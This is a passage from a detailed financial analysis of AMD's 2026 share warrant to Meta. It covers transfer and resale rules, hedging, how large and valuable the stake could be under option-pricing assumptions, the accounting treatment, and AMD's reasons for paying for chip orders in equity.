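Meta gains the right to vote and receive dividends only when it exercises the warrant and AMD issues the shares, even if it could have exercised earlier. The shares are common stock with the same vote per share as other holders' stock. The warrant gives Meta no seat on AMD's board and no veto over its decisions, but it doesn't require Meta to vote with AMD's management.

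Other investors might not learn at once that Meta had become a shareholder. US securities law generally requires investors to disclose a holding publicly once it passes 5% of a company, which for AMD is about 82 million shares. A first tranche could be well below that. AMD might still disclose the new shares in its quarterly accounts, since it has been reporting on the warrant's status.

### Who may buy the shares

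The warrant's transfer limits prevent Meta from selling its chance of earning future tranches to a bank or hedge fund without AMD's consent. The shares are much less restricted.

Once Meta has exercised the warrant, it can sell the resulting shares to almost anyone, but it needs AMD's consent to transfer them to the "Restricted Persons" listed in Exhibit D. AMD has redacted the names. Its competitors are likely candidates, since AMD would not want a rival to acquire a large block of its stock in a private deal.

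The restriction does not apply to ordinary sales through a broker, where Meta doesn't know who the buyer is, or to public offerings run by banks. It also doesn't apply to block trades (sales of a large number of shares at once) if Meta doesn't know the buyer beforehand. A company on the list could therefore still get some of Meta's shares by buying AMD stock on the exchange, and Meta has no duty to investigate who buys its shares there.

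Meta must give AMD at least five business days' notice of large private transfers. The threshold is 10 million shares, or 10% of average daily trading volume if that is higher. Market sales are exempt from this requirement too, so Meta could sell 10 million shares through brokers without warning AMD under this clause.

### How soon Meta could sell

Securities law may make Meta wait longer to sell the shares than the contract does. AMD is issuing the warrant shares without registering them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Investors can't immediately resell unregistered shares to the public unless the sale is registered or exempt.

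The usual exemption is Rule 144, which generally requires an investor to hold shares in a company like AMD for six months. If Meta pays in cash, the six months start when it exercises the warrant. After a cashless exercise, the time Meta has held the warrant may also count. Meta has held it since February 2026, so it might be able to sell the shares immediately. In the earlier example, giving up 200 shares instead of paying $100,000 could let Meta sell six months sooner.

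Meta may not qualify for this treatment. The rule doesn't allow it for warrants that the holder received without paying or taking any investment risk, as employees do with stock options. Meta paid no cash for its warrant, but it committed to buying a gigawatt of chips. Rule 144 also limits how much stock an "affiliate", broadly a company with control over AMD, can sell in any three months. A holder of less than 10% with no board seat often isn't an affiliate, but that depends on its whole relationship with AMD.

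Registration avoids the holding period. AMD's *Registration Rights Agreement* (2026), which the company signed with Meta on the same day as the warrant, gives Meta several ways to obtain it:

- Meta can require AMD to register one public offering run by banks, if the sale is likely to raise at least $100 million. AMD must try to register the shares within 30 days, but it can postpone this for up to 75 days if the timing would harm the company.
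- If AMD registers an offering of its own stock, Meta can ask to include its shares. AMD's shares take priority if the banks think the combined offering is too large.
- AMD must help with registered block trades, up to one per calendar year and five in total.

AMD pays the registration costs, and Meta pays the banks' commissions. The numerical limits restrict how much AMD must help, not how many shares Meta may sell. Once Rule 144 allows it, Meta can also sell through brokers as often as it likes.

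AMD may already have completed the registration. EconoTimes' *AMD Shares Extend Losses After Resale Filing* (2026) reports that AMD filed on 23 November 2026 to register up to 336.9 million shares for resale, most of them linked to warrants and acquisitions. The Meta and OpenAI warrants together cover 320 million shares, so the total probably includes both. If so, Meta could sell its shares soon after receiving them, without relying on Rule 144. Registering shares does not issue new ones, and the filing does not mean that any have vested or that Meta plans to sell.

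Meta may sometimes also have to wait because insider-trading law restricts sales based on important information that other investors lack. Meta could have such information because it works with AMD on unreleased chips and knows its own future orders. Companies often deal with this restriction by setting up a trading plan in advance, when they have no such information. The warrant expressly allows Meta to sell under such a plan.

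### Whether Meta may hedge

Meta might also want to protect itself against a fall in AMD's share price before it can sell. It could hedge by making another investment that gains value when AMD's shares fall. One method is a short sale, in which Meta would borrow AMD shares, sell them and buy replacements later, making a profit if the price had dropped.

The OpenAI warrant opens with a notice that the warrant and its shares may not be "pledged" (offered as security for a loan) or "hedged" except as securities law allows. The notice on the Meta warrant omits both words. Someone probably removed them on purpose, because AMD used the same law firm for both contracts and long passages are identical. The most likely explanation is that Meta asked for more freedom.

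That doesn't prove Meta is allowed to hedge. The notice bars Meta from disposing of the warrant or shares "directly or indirectly" except as the securities rules allow, and a lawyer could argue that some hedges amount to an indirect sale. Meta must also comply with a further notice in Exhibit C, which AMD has redacted. The missing words on hedging may be in that notice or in the unpublished purchase agreement. On the public text alone, Meta seems to have more room to hedge than OpenAI.

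Hedging would be risky before a tranche vests. Suppose Meta sells 10 million borrowed AMD shares at $450, expecting to replace them with shares from the warrant. If the price rises to $600 and Meta misses the purchase milestone, it has to buy the replacements on the market and loses $1.5 billion. Hedging would be most useful for shares that have vested but are not yet exercisable, especially if Meta is confident of meeting the remaining conditions. Once the shares are exercisable and free to trade, Meta can sell them instead of hedging.

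### A lasting owner or a quick seller

The public terms set no minimum holding period after exercise and no limit on how many shares Meta can sell on the market. With antitrust clearance and registration in place, Meta could exercise the warrant, receive the shares within five business days and start selling them the day they arrive. It would not need to keep any to earn the next tranche, unless the redacted conditions require it.

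Meta also has little financial reason to exercise the warrant quickly. It can wait until 2031 and still benefit from any rise in AMD's share price, because the exercise price is only one cent and the contract compensates it for dividends. Even if Meta sells each tranche immediately, it will have an interest in AMD's share price for as long as it hopes to earn more shares, though that interest may not be strong enough to align the two companies.

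Meta's registration rights can last until February 2036, five years after the warrant expires, so Meta could keep shares for years and still have AMD's help in selling them. How long to hold them is Meta's choice, and it has not announced its plans.

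## What Meta could gain: the size and value of the stake

If Meta earned all 160 million shares and exercised the warrant in full, it would have a stake of a little under 9% in AMD, worth about $72 billion at early December 2026 prices. It owns none of these shares yet. The warrant's value now depends mostly on how many chips Meta goes on to buy.

### Why the full stake is less than 10%

Meta would own about 8.9% of AMD if it received all 160 million shares. AMD had 1,630,410,843 shares on 30 January 2026, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), and the new shares it would create for Meta would bring the total to about 1,790 million. The usual figure of 10% comes from dividing 160 million by the existing shares alone, which gives 9.8%.

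If OpenAI also took all of its shares, the total would rise again and Meta's percentage would fall. The table shows the result for two later share counts. AMD had 1,632 million shares on 29 July (AMD, *Form 10-Q*, 2026) and 1,656 million on 18 November (Scott, *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion*, 2026).

| Percentage | July count (millions of shares) | November count (millions of shares) |
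|---|---|---|
| Meta's shares as a share of existing stock | 160 / 1,632 = 9.8% | 160 / 1,656 = 9.7% |
| Meta's stake if only Meta exercises | 160 / 1,792 = 8.9% | 160 / 1,816 = 8.8% |
| Meta's stake if OpenAI exercises too | 160 / 1,952 = 8.2% | 160 / 1,976 = 8.1% |
| Meta and OpenAI together | 320 / 1,952 = 16.4% | 320 / 1,976 = 16.2% |

AMD added about 24 million shares between the two dates. Roughly 15 million of them went to the sellers of World Labs, an AI company that AMD bought, according to EconoTimes. Staff share plans probably account for most of the rest.

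Press reports also describe the two warrants together as either 19.3% or 16.2% of AMD. Both figures are correct, because the 320 million new shares would increase the share count by 19.3% and make up 16.2% of the larger total. An investor who owns 1% of AMD today would own 0.91% if Meta exercised its warrant in full, and 0.84% if OpenAI also did.

For Meta to own a true 10%, the warrant would have to cover about 184 million shares, and OpenAI would have to take none.

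The percentages will keep changing until 2031. In June 2026, AMD could still issue 107 million shares under its main staff plan. If it issued all of them on top of both warrants, Meta's stake would be about 7.7%. AMD also had $9.2 billion left for share buybacks. At $450 a share, that would retire about 20 million shares and raise Meta's stake from 8.1% to 8.2%.

### The full stake at different prices

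The one-cent exercise price is too small to matter here, so the full stake is worth AMD's share price multiplied by 160 million.

| AMD share price | When it applied | Value of 160 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| $197 | Just before the announcement | $31.5 billion |
| $370.40 | Low for November 2026 | $59.3 billion |
| $450 | Approximate price in early December | $72.0 billion |
| $600 | Threshold for the final tranche | $96.0 billion |
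| $658.52 | All-time high in October | $105.4 billion |

Every $10 change in AMD's share price changes the value of 160 million shares by $1.6 billion. The share price fell 10.88% on 30 October and another 7.52% on the next trading day, 2 November, according to the price history cited by EconoTimes. The value of that many shares fell by almost $16 billion over those two days.

These figures are maximums, because Meta may earn only some of the shares. None had vested or become exercisable by 26 September 2026, according to an International Business Times report on AMD's quarterly filing. In November, AMD said it did not expect Meta or OpenAI to be able to exercise their warrants within 60 days of 18 November, a period ending in mid-January 2027. AMD probably chose 60 days because US securities rules generally treat an investor as already owning any shares it has the right to acquire within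 that time. Under those rules, Meta does not currently count as owning any AMD shares through the warrant.

Meta can earn all 160 million shares only if AMD's share price reaches $600 at some point. The lower prices in the table would therefore apply to a full stake only if the price later fell. For example, the full stake would be worth $31.5 billion if the shares reached $600 and then fell to $197.

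Scott calls the final tranche the largest block of shares, but AMD has not published the size of any tranche. If it is the largest, more of the stake depends on the sixth gigawatt and the $600 price than it would if all the tranches were equal.

Multiplying by the market price also leaves out the effect of the new shares on that price. Suppose investors did not know about the warrant, and AMD issued all 160 million shares at once when its price was $448. The company would still be worth about $743 billion, but that value would be spread over more shares, so each would be worth about $409. Meta's stake would be worth $65 billion rather than $72 billion. Investors do know about the warrant, so the December price probably already reflects some of this effect.

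### How to value a share Meta might not get

A right to receive a share only under certain conditions is worth less than the share itself, and option pricing can be used to estimate how much less. The calculations below are illustrative because AMD has redacted most of the terms needed for a proper valuation.

We assume for now that Meta is certain to buy all six gigawatts and meet the exercise conditions. We also assume that the $600 threshold stays met once AMD's price has touched it. Meta then gets each share in the final tranche if the price touches $600 within five years of the deal, and otherwise gets nothing.

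This claim is easiest to value in AMD shares rather than dollars. AMD pays no dividend and the exercise price is almost zero, so the right to receive a share in 2029 is worth the same today as owning a share now. The payoff is one share regardless of when it arrives, so the claim is worth today's share price multiplied by the probability that the stock touches $600.

That probability differs from the ordinary one because using the share as the unit of account gives more weight to outcomes where the share is worth more. For example, a share might trade at $200 and be worth either $600 or $100 in a year, with interest rates at zero. If investors demand no extra return for risk, the price implies a 20% chance of $600, because 0.2 × $600 + 0.8 × $100 = $200. A claim that delivers the share only in the good case is worth 0.2 × $600 = $120, which is 0.6 of today's share price, so the probability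 of the good case is 0.6 when measured in shares.

AMD's share price can take many more paths than that. The standard simplification, which the Black-Scholes option model also uses, is a price that moves continuously with constant volatility. The value of the claim is then:

V = S × P

P = N((aT − b) / (σ√T)) + e^(2ab/σ²) × N((−aT − b) / (σ√T))

- V is the value of the claim to one share.
- S is today's share price, $197.
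- P is the probability of touching $600, with the share as the unit of account.
- b is the natural logarithm of 600/S, which measures how far the price has to rise. Here it is 1.114.
- σ is the volatility, a measure of how widely the price varies over a year. Here it is 0.55, or 55%.
- r is the interest rate, 0.04.
- a is r + σ²/2, the average growth rate of the logarithm of the price when shares are the unit. Here it is 0.191.
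- T is the time available, 5 years.
- N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable, the familiar bell curve, is below x.

With these numbers, aT is 0.956 and σ√T is 1.230. The first term is N(−0.128), or 0.449, and the second is 4.089 × N(−1.683), or 0.189. Their sum, P, is 0.64, so the claim is worth about $126, compared with $197 for an ordinary AMD share.

Under the same assumptions, but with dollars as the unit, the probability that AMD would reach $600 is about 23%, so the 0.64 is not a forecast of a 64% chance. The claim is worth much more than 23% of a share because, whenever it pays out, the share Meta receives is worth about $600.

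The two parts of the formula can also be used to value one of the redacted terms, which is whether price peaks before the last day count. The 0.449 is the probability, again in shares, that the price is above $600 on the last day. If the vesting schedule tested the price only on that day, the claim would be worth about $88. Letting earlier peaks count would therefore have been worth about $37 a share to Meta in February.

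### Changing the volatility and the chance of six gigawatts

The valuation assumes 55% volatility, which corresponds to typical daily moves of about 3.5%. That does not look too high for a share that fell 11% and then 7.5% on consecutive trading days. But volatility changes, and the valuation is sensitive to it.

Meta may also not buy all six gigawatts, so the last three columns below show the value of the claim multiplied by an assumed chance that Meta buys the full amount.

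| Volatility | P | Value if Meta is certain to buy 6 gigawatts | 75% chance | 50% chance | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.43 | $85 | $64 | $42 | $21 |
| 55% | 0.64 | $126 | $94 | $63 | $31 |
| 70% | 0.77 | $152 | $114 | $76 | $38 |

Higher volatility makes the warrant more valuable because it gives AMD's shares a better chance of reaching $600. It also makes deeper falls more likely, but Meta has paid no cash for the warrant and can't lose more than the warrant itself.

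Assuming 55% volatility and a 50% chance that Meta's orders reach six gigawatts, the claim is worth $63 per share. If all 160 million shares had the same conditions, the whole warrant would have been worth about $10 billion in February, roughly a third of the $31.5 billion ceiling. On those assumptions, the true value was probably higher because the earlier tranches require fewer chips and a lower share price, although the exercise conditions reduce it.

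Multiplying the two probabilities is also correct only if they are independent, and they probably aren't. Strong demand for AI chips would make Meta more likely to buy and AMD's shares more likely to rise. If the two conditions went together as closely as possible, a 50% chance of six gigawatts would make the claim worth about $98. If they clashed as much as possible, it would be worth $27. (The 50% must also be a probability measured in shares, which adds another layer of judgement to a number that is already a guess.)

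### What changed after AMD's shares rose

On 4 December 2026, AMD's share price was $448.31 and the warrant had about 4.2 years left. The price was much closer to $600 than in the earlier calculation, and it may not have needed to reach that level again. The next table repeats the calculation with the same volatility and interest rate for three possible versions of the final price test.

| Version of the $600 test | P | Value per share if Meta is certain to buy 6 gigawatts | Value per share at a 50% chance | 160 million shares at a 50% chance |
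|---|---|---|---|---|
| The September close above $600 counts permanently | 1 | $448 | $224 | $35.9 billion |
| The price must touch $600 again before the warrant expires | 0.92 | $410 | $205 | $32.8 billion |
| The price must be above $600 on the last day | 0.68 | $303 | $152 | $24.2 billion |

The last column again treats every share as if it were in the final tranche.

In February, the price threshold reduced the value of a final-tranche share by more than a third, even if Meta was certain to make the required purchases. By December, a requirement that AMD's stock reach $600 again would reduce it by only about 8%. Halving the chance that Meta buys six gigawatts still halves every figure in the last two columns. Evidence about Meta's orders is therefore more useful for valuing the warrant now than another estimate of AMD's volatility.

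AMD must itself estimate the warrants' fair value because it classifies them as liabilities until they meet certain conditions to be treated as equity. In its report for the quarter to June, AMD gave no fair value for either warrant and recorded no effect on its results. The $1.1 billion charge for the third quarter covers both warrants, but it is one quarter's accounting cost, not an estimate of either warrant's full value.

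The fee table in AMD's November share registration gives a larger figure. According to Scott, it values each registered share at $446.78, or $71.5 billion for Meta's 160 million shares. Companies supply this value so that the SEC can calculate its registration fee. The total is also easy to misread because it doesn't account for the chance that the shares never vest.

### The gain compared with Meta's spending

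In January 2026, Meta forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year. The full stake at $450 a share would equal more than half of the middle of that range. But Meta would earn the shares over about five years, so a yearly comparison is fairer:

| Assumption | Total value | Value per year over five years | Percentage of $125 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| February illustration, 50% chance of 6 gigawatts | $10 billion | $2 billion | 1.6% |
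| December illustration, September close counts, 50% chance | $36 billion | $7.2 billion | 5.8% |
| Full stake at $450 | $72 billion | $14.4 billion | 11.5% |
| Full stake at $600 | $96 billion | $19.2 billion | 15.4% |

Even the larger amounts would not pay for Meta's building programme. Meta would also receive the shares after it had paid for the chips, and would have to sell the shares to get cash.

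Spending on AMD chips matters more to Meta's choice of chips than total capital spending, which includes buildings, power equipment and other suppliers' chips. Meta could buy up to $60 billion of AMD chips over five years, according to a Reuters report cited by Colliander. At $450 a share, the full stake would be worth more than all of those purchases and would equal $12 billion per gigawatt. The $60 billion is at the low end of the plausible range, but even if the chips cost twice as much, a gain of this size could affect which supplier Meta chose.

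### Whether it would change which chips Meta buys

Meta has already committed to buying the first gigawatt of chips, so the warrant can now influence only its decisions about the other five. For each decision, the relevant gain is the value of the shares Meta could earn with the next purchase.

Suppose Meta has bought five gigawatts of AMD's chips and is choosing a supplier for a sixth. If the final tranche is one-sixth of the total, or 26.7 million shares, and AMD's shares are at $450, the tranche would be worth $12 billion. Suppose also that, leaving the tranche aside, AMD's chips would leave Meta $6 billion worse off than a competitor's, because they do less work for the money or because Meta has to adapt its software. Meta should then choose AMD if it thinks the tranche has more than a 50% chance of vesting and becoming exercisable. If it puts the chance at 40%, the tranche is worth $4.8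 billion to it, and the competitor is the better choice.

The incentive also weakens when AMD's share price falls. At $200, the same tranche would be worth at most $5.3 billion, less than the $6 billion disadvantage even if it were certain to vest. AMD's shares might be that low because its chips had fallen behind, so the warrant would give Meta the least reason to keep buying at a time when AMD badly needed the orders.

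Meta also has reasons to buy from AMD apart from the warrant. It was using Instinct GPUs before the deal, and it wants more than one supplier. Colliander reports that Bob O'Donnell, chief analyst at Technalysis Research, told Reuters that the incentives probably mattered for some of AMD's sales, but that unmet demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia was the bigger factor. If this is true of Meta, it will earn some of the shares through purchases it would have made anyway.

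The warrant therefore seems more likely to affect how much Meta buys from AMD than whether it buys at all. It should influence Meta most when the two suppliers' chips are close in cost and performance and Meta is near a purchase milestone. A chip that can't run Meta's models well enough, or that arrives a year late, could easily cost Meta more than a tranche is worth.

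## The warrant as a discount on chips, and what it costs AMD

Meta pays AMD for the chips and, if the warrant's conditions are met, gets part of the value back in AMD shares. The warrant is similar to a volume rebate, the refund a supplier gives a customer who buys more than an agreed amount. But a normal rebate is a fixed sum or a percentage of the price, while the value of this one depends on AMD's share price, so AMD could not know in February 2026 how large a discount it was giving.

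### The tax clause

In section 15 of the contract, AMD and Meta agree that, for income tax purposes, they will treat the warrant as "a sales discount, allowance, or rebate" on the chips that Meta buys or leases. They also agree that the warrant is not payment for services, and that Meta has no compensation income when AMD issues it or Meta exercises it. Neither company may take a different position on its US income taxes unless the law requires it.

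Suppose Meta exercises the warrant for shares worth $12 billion. If the shares were pay for services, Meta would have $12 billion of extra taxable income and would owe about $2.5 billion at the 21% federal rate. If they are a rebate, Meta instead treats the chips as having cost $12 billion less. This reduces its deductions for the chips, so Meta may only be postponing much of the tax. A discount normally reduces AMD's taxable income from its sales.

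The clause is only moderate evidence that the warrant is a discount, because both companies may have tax reasons to prefer that description, and the tax authorities don't have to accept it. The vesting conditions are better evidence. Meta earns no shares unless it buys chips, and the public documents list nothing else that it must supply in return. The redacted exercise conditions could include something else, such as engineering work for AMD, in which case part of the warrant would be payment for that work.

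### When the cost reaches AMD's accounts

The Financial Accounting Standards Board's revenue standard, Topic 606, requires a US company that gives a customer shares or warrants as part of a sale to subtract their value from revenue, as it would with a cash rebate. If the equity pays for a separate good or service from the customer, the company instead records it like any other purchase.

A company makes this deduction when it records revenue from the related goods or when it promises the equity, whichever is later. AMD promised the warrant before it had shipped any of the new chips, so it records the cost as it ships them, without waiting for a tranche to vest.

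This is why AMD reported no effect from either warrant in the first half of 2026, although its shares had reached $558 in June. Volume shipments of the new GPUs did not begin until the following quarter.

AMD bases the deduction from revenue on the warrant's fair value on the grant date. That value is lower than the market price of the shares because it allows for the chance that AMD's share price never reaches the thresholds. If the warrant later becomes more valuable, Topic 606 requires AMD to record the change on another line of the income statement instead of reducing revenue further.

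If a warrant counts as equity, the company keeps the original value in its accounts. If it counts as a liability, meaning something the company still owes, the company must revalue it at the end of every quarter until it settles the warrant or can reclassify it as equity.

Both AMD warrants count as liabilities for now, and AMD does not name the conditions they must meet to become equity. The redacted exercise conditions may be keeping them from qualifying, because an award generally counts as a liability if it depends on something besides the company's share price and the usual kinds of service or performance target.

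### Why a rising share price raises the cost

The oven maker from the earlier example can show how the two steps work. Suppose it promises a bread company one share for every oven it delivers, with no other conditions. Each oven costs $200, and a share is worth $50 on the day of the promise.

| Quarter | Ovens delivered | Share price at the end | Taken off revenue | Revaluation | Total owed at the end |
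|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $80 | $500 | $300 charge | $800 |
| 2 | 20 | $100 | $1,000 | $1,200 charge | $3,000 |
| 3 | 0 | $70 | $0 | $900 gain | $2,100 |

In the first quarter, the oven maker reports revenue of $1,500 instead of $2,000, because it subtracts $50 for each oven. It also records a charge of $300, because the 10 shares it now owes are worth $80 each, $30 more than on the day of the promise. The charge is four times as large in the second quarter, although the share price rises by only $20. Most of the increase comes from the 20 new shares, each worth $50 more than on the day of the promise. In the third quarter, the company books a gain without selling anything, because the share price falls.

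By the end, the oven maker has recorded a total cost of $2,100, the value of the 30 shares. Of that, $1,500 is a reduction in revenue and $600 comes from the revaluations.

AMD's charges will depend on how many shares it treats as earned through shipments and how far its share price has risen since it issued the warrants. According to Colliander, AMD identifies its share price in its third-quarter report as the main influence on the warrants' value. The warrants therefore reduce AMD's reported profit most when its share price is high.

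### The charge in the third quarter of 2026

AMD recorded a non-cash charge of $1,097 million for the Meta and OpenAI warrants together in the quarter to 26 September 2026. This was the first time either deal had reduced AMD's reported earnings, according to International Business Times. None of the shares had vested by then, which is consistent with the rule that AMD records the cost as it ships chips.

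AMD's net income for the quarter was $2,428 million, according to dpa-AFX's *Advanced Micro Devices Inc. Announces Advance In Q3 Profit* (2026). Without the charge, and ignoring any effect on tax, it would have been about $3.5 billion, so the charge reduced profit by almost a third. The charge came to 66 cents a share. AMD earned $1.46 a share under standard US accounting rules (GAAP) and $2.09 on its adjusted measure, which leaves out the charge and several other items.

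The charge probably did not reduce AMD's reported revenue of $13.4 billion. International Business Times calls it a "warrant revaluation", and Topic 606 excludes revaluations from revenue. If that label is accurate, AMD should have subtracted a separate, smaller amount from revenue for the warrants' original value.

The $1,097 million charge is small compared with the market value of all 320 million shares under the two warrants, which was over $190 billion in late September. A rough calculation suggests that few of the shares had been earned. AMD's stock was then trading at around $600, about $400 more than when it issued the Meta warrant. If each earned share had gained $400 in value, the charge would correspond to about 2.7 million shares, less than 1% of the total. With equal tranches, that would represent about a tenth of a gigawatt for Meta and OpenAI combined, a plausible amount for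 the first quarter of shipments, though the split between the two could be very uneven.

Jean Hu told analysts in November that she expected the quarterly revaluations to grow, according to Colliander, who cites Seeking Alpha. They could grow even though AMD's share price has fallen since September. At $448 a share, AMD would record a gain of about $410 million on the 2.7 million shares in this estimate. But if it shipped Meta and OpenAI another quarter of a gigawatt of chips, it would count about 6.7 million more shares as earned, each worth roughly $250 more than at the start. They would add a charge of about $1.7 billion, which after the gain would leave a net charge of around $1.3 billion.

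Hu also said that dilution would begin only when the customers met the shipment and other commercial conditions, and that AMD would say more about the timing during 2027. AMD therefore records the cost before it issues the new shares. If a tranche never vests, AMD's liability for it will eventually fall to zero and the cost will largely reverse.

### Two reported values for the order

The warrant's value as a percentage discount depends on what Meta will pay for the chips, and AMD has not published a price. Reuters puts Meta's possible purchases at up to $60 billion over five years, as Colliander reports. The Wall Street Journal says the deal could be worth more than $100 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD shares jump 8% on $100B+ AI chip deal with Meta* (2026). Over six gigawatts, the two figures imply about $10 billion and $17 billion per gigawatt.

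Neither figure comes with a published calculation, so any explanation of the gap is partly guesswork. The lower figure equals six times $10 billion, the smallest amount that fits Hu's forecast of "double digit billions" per gigawatt. It may be a cautious minimum that news outlets changed to "up to" as they repeated it.

The two reports may also count different products. Reuters' figure is for AI chips, while the Journal's is for the whole deal, which also includes two generations of AMD's server processors, codenamed Venice and Verano. Those processors are unlikely to explain all of the difference, because they would have to bring in $40 billion over five years, or $8 billion a year, from one customer. AMD's entire data-centre business, including AI chips, took in $12.5 billion in the first half of 2026.

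The rest of the rack could be a larger part of it. At the rack prices Mujtaba reported, and with 2 kilowatts per GPU, a gigawatt of complete Helios systems would cost about $35 billion, and six gigawatts would cost more than $200 billion, twice the Journal's figure. Some of that money would go to server makers and other suppliers rather than AMD.

### The discount per gigawatt

If the tranches were equal, Meta would receive 26.7 million shares for each gigawatt. The next table compares the value of those shares with three possible prices for a gigawatt of chips.

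| Value of one share | Value of 26.7 million shares | Discount if a gigawatt costs $10 billion | Discount at $17 billion | Discount at $35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $126, the February estimate for a final-tranche share | $3.4 billion | 34% | 20% | 10% |
| $200 | $5.3 billion | 53% | 31% | 15% |
| $454, in late November 2026 | $12.1 billion | 121% | 71% | 35% |
| $600 | $16.0 billion | 160% | 94% | 46% |

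The late November row comes from Scott, who valued the full 160 million shares at $72.6 billion. A discount above 100% means the shares would be worth more than Meta paid for the chips.

The first row is the best guide to what AMD thought it was giving away. It uses the earlier estimate of a final-tranche share's value in February, assuming Meta was certain to buy the chips. Shares in the earlier tranches have lower price thresholds, so they were worth somewhat more, up to the market price of $197. On this basis, AMD offered Meta a discount of roughly $3.4 billion to $5.3 billion per gigawatt. That is large, but a supplier might offer it to a very big customer, especially if the price per gigawatt is closer to $35 billion than to $10 billion.

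The later rows show that the discount had more than doubled by November as the share price rose, although neither company had changed the terms. A cash rebate of $4 billion per gigawatt would not have changed.

Another way to judge the size of the discount is to compare it with AMD's profit on the chips. In the June quarter, AMD kept 54% of revenue across all its products after the direct cost of making them. At that margin, AMD would keep $9.2 billion from a gigawatt sold for $17 billion, which is less than the November value of the shares, or $18.9 billion from one sold for $35 billion, which is well above it. The margin on Helios systems may well be lower, since AMD has to buy a lot of memory and other parts for them. The orders may also have helped AMD win other customers, which would count toward whether the discount was justified.

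All these percentages depend on the tranches being equal. If the first tranche were 10 million shares, Meta would have earned shares worth $4.5 billion at the November price for the first gigawatt, and an average of $13.6 billion for each of the other five. Meta would then have received a small discount on the gigawatt it had to buy and larger ones on the gigawatts it could refuse.

### Whether adjusted earnings flatter AMD

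AMD's adjusted earnings leave out the revaluation charge, and there is a reasonable case for doing that. The charge uses no cash, and much of it depends on AMD's share price on the last day of the quarter. The shares fell by almost $100 over two trading days, 30 October and 2 November, according to the closing prices in EconoTimes. If AMD had treated 10 million shares as earned by then, ending the quarter after the fall instead of before it would have raised profit by about $1 billion, with no change in chip sales. Investors therefore learn little from the charge about whether AMD is selling more chips at a better margin.

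AMD also leaves some gains out of its adjusted earnings. Adjusted earnings were 63 cents a share above the standard figure, but the warrant charge alone was 66 cents. So the other exclusions must have reduced adjusted earnings by about 3 cents overall, even though they normally include large costs such as staff shares. Investment gains may be the reason, as AMD had $549 million of them in the first half of the year. In the second quarter, before any warrant charge, adjusted earnings were $1.66 a share and standard earnings were $1.38, according to AMD (2026).

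The argument against leaving the charge out of adjusted earnings is that the warrants helped AMD win the sales. AMD's adjusted earnings include the profit from the chips it ships to Meta, but leave out part of what it gives Meta for buying them. AMD also expects the charge to recur and grow for as long as the warrants remain liabilities, unlike a one-off cost such as closing a factory. By the end, Meta may own shares worth tens of billions of dollars.

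A defender of the adjusted figure could argue that it will still reflect the cost, because profit will be divided among more shares. Once a holder has met all the conditions for buying shares at almost no cost, US accounting rules include those shares in the share count, even if the holder hasn't bought them yet. In the third quarter, AMD had an adjusted profit of about $3.5 billion and about 1,663 million shares. Adding Meta's 160 million shares would have reduced adjusted earnings from $2.09 a share to $1.91, and adding OpenAI's as well would have reduced them to $1.75. Including both the revaluation and the extra shares would arguably count the same cost twice.

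That answer is weaker while the share count excludes the warrant shares. In its June accounts, AMD listed 27 million potential new shares, all from employee plans. Until Meta meets the warrant's conditions, adjusted earnings will include profits from the chips but neither the revaluation nor the dilution. An investor who multiplies $2.09 by four to estimate a year's earnings per share will overstate what AMD would earn per share after issuing the warrant shares.

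If the $1,097 million that AMD leaves out of adjusted earnings is only a revaluation, and AMD does not add the warrants' original value back to revenue, then adjusted earnings already include the discount at roughly its February value. They omit only the increase caused by the higher share price, which is a defensible way to measure how the chip business is doing. If AMD also added back the original value, adjusted earnings would treat the discounted chips as if AMD had sold them at full price, which would be much harder to defend.

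The choice of measure affects a forecast AMD made when it announced the deal. Hu said AMD expected the partnership to be "accretive to our non-GAAP earnings per share", meaning it would raise adjusted earnings per share, SiliconANGLE reports. Meta's full stake would increase the share count by nearly 10%, so adjusted profit would have to rise by the same proportion to keep earnings per share level. At the third-quarter rate of profit, that is about $1.3 billion more a year. Even on the low estimate of a $60 billion order, Meta would buy $12 billion of chips a year, and AMD would need to keep about 11% of that as adjusted profit after tax. In the third quarter, it kept about 26% of its revenue on that measure.

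AMD could therefore keep its promise even if Meta's AMD shares were worth more than Meta's chip order. This would happen at $450 a share if the order came to $60 billion. The new shares would remain outstanding after 2031, whether or not Meta kept buying chips.

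## Why AMD would trade equity for orders

On the February call, Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, asked Lisa Su why AMD needed to give up 10% of its equity if its product was so good. Timothy Arcuri of UBS then asked whether Meta would have made the deal without the shares. Su answered both questions in general terms, and AMD has not published a full justification since. But her statements and Jean Hu's add up to an argument with four premises:

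1. AMD needs a few very large customers to compete with Nvidia and improve its software.
2. Paying in shares uses no cash, and AMD owes the shares only if the orders arrive.
3. A customer that expects to own AMD shares wants AMD to succeed.
4. AMD's shareholders make a large gain before the full dilution reaches them.

### AMD needs very large customers

Much of Nvidia's lead is in software. AI models run on GPUs through libraries of ready-made calculations and "kernels", small programs that run those calculations on a particular chip. If this software is poorly written, even a fast GPU spends much of its time waiting. Nvidia's version is CUDA, and AMD's is ROCm. ABI Research describes AMD as still working to catch up. Engineers find many of the weak spots only when someone runs demanding models on thousands of GPUs, so a customer like Meta helps improve ROCm just by using it.

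According to AMD's transcript of the call, Su said "95-plus percent" of the software effort for Meta's custom GPU would carry over to other Instinct customers because the chip shares the MI450's architecture. The chip should also cost AMD little to develop because, Hu said, it needs no extra tape-out, the expensive step of sending a finished design to the factory.

But Meta was already buying Instinct GPUs and helping with the software. In March 2026, Su said the time customers need to optimise their models for AMD's GPUs had fallen from "a number of months" in early MI300 installations to "a short number of days", according to MarketBeat's *Advanced Micro Devices CEO Lisa Su Teases MI450 Ramp*. AMD made that progress before it shipped Meta any chips under the new agreement. Su also nearly conceded Arcuri's point when she told him "without this strategic agreement, I think we would have done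 well".

She answered that the agreement made the relationship much bigger. Six gigawatts is more than six times what Meta had installed before. A large order also helps AMD plan, because the company has to reserve factory capacity and memory long before it sells the chips.

That is a good answer for the first gigawatt, which Meta must buy, but a weaker one for the other five. On the day of the announcement, Briefing.com's *Advanced Micro Devices soars on massive multi-year AI infrastructure deal with Meta* (2026) called the dilution significant and asked whether Meta had made "take-or-pay" commitments, which require a buyer to pay for an agreed quantity even if it no longer wants it. Mark Lipacis of Evercore ISI asked Su the same question, and Su described only the first gigawatt as committed.

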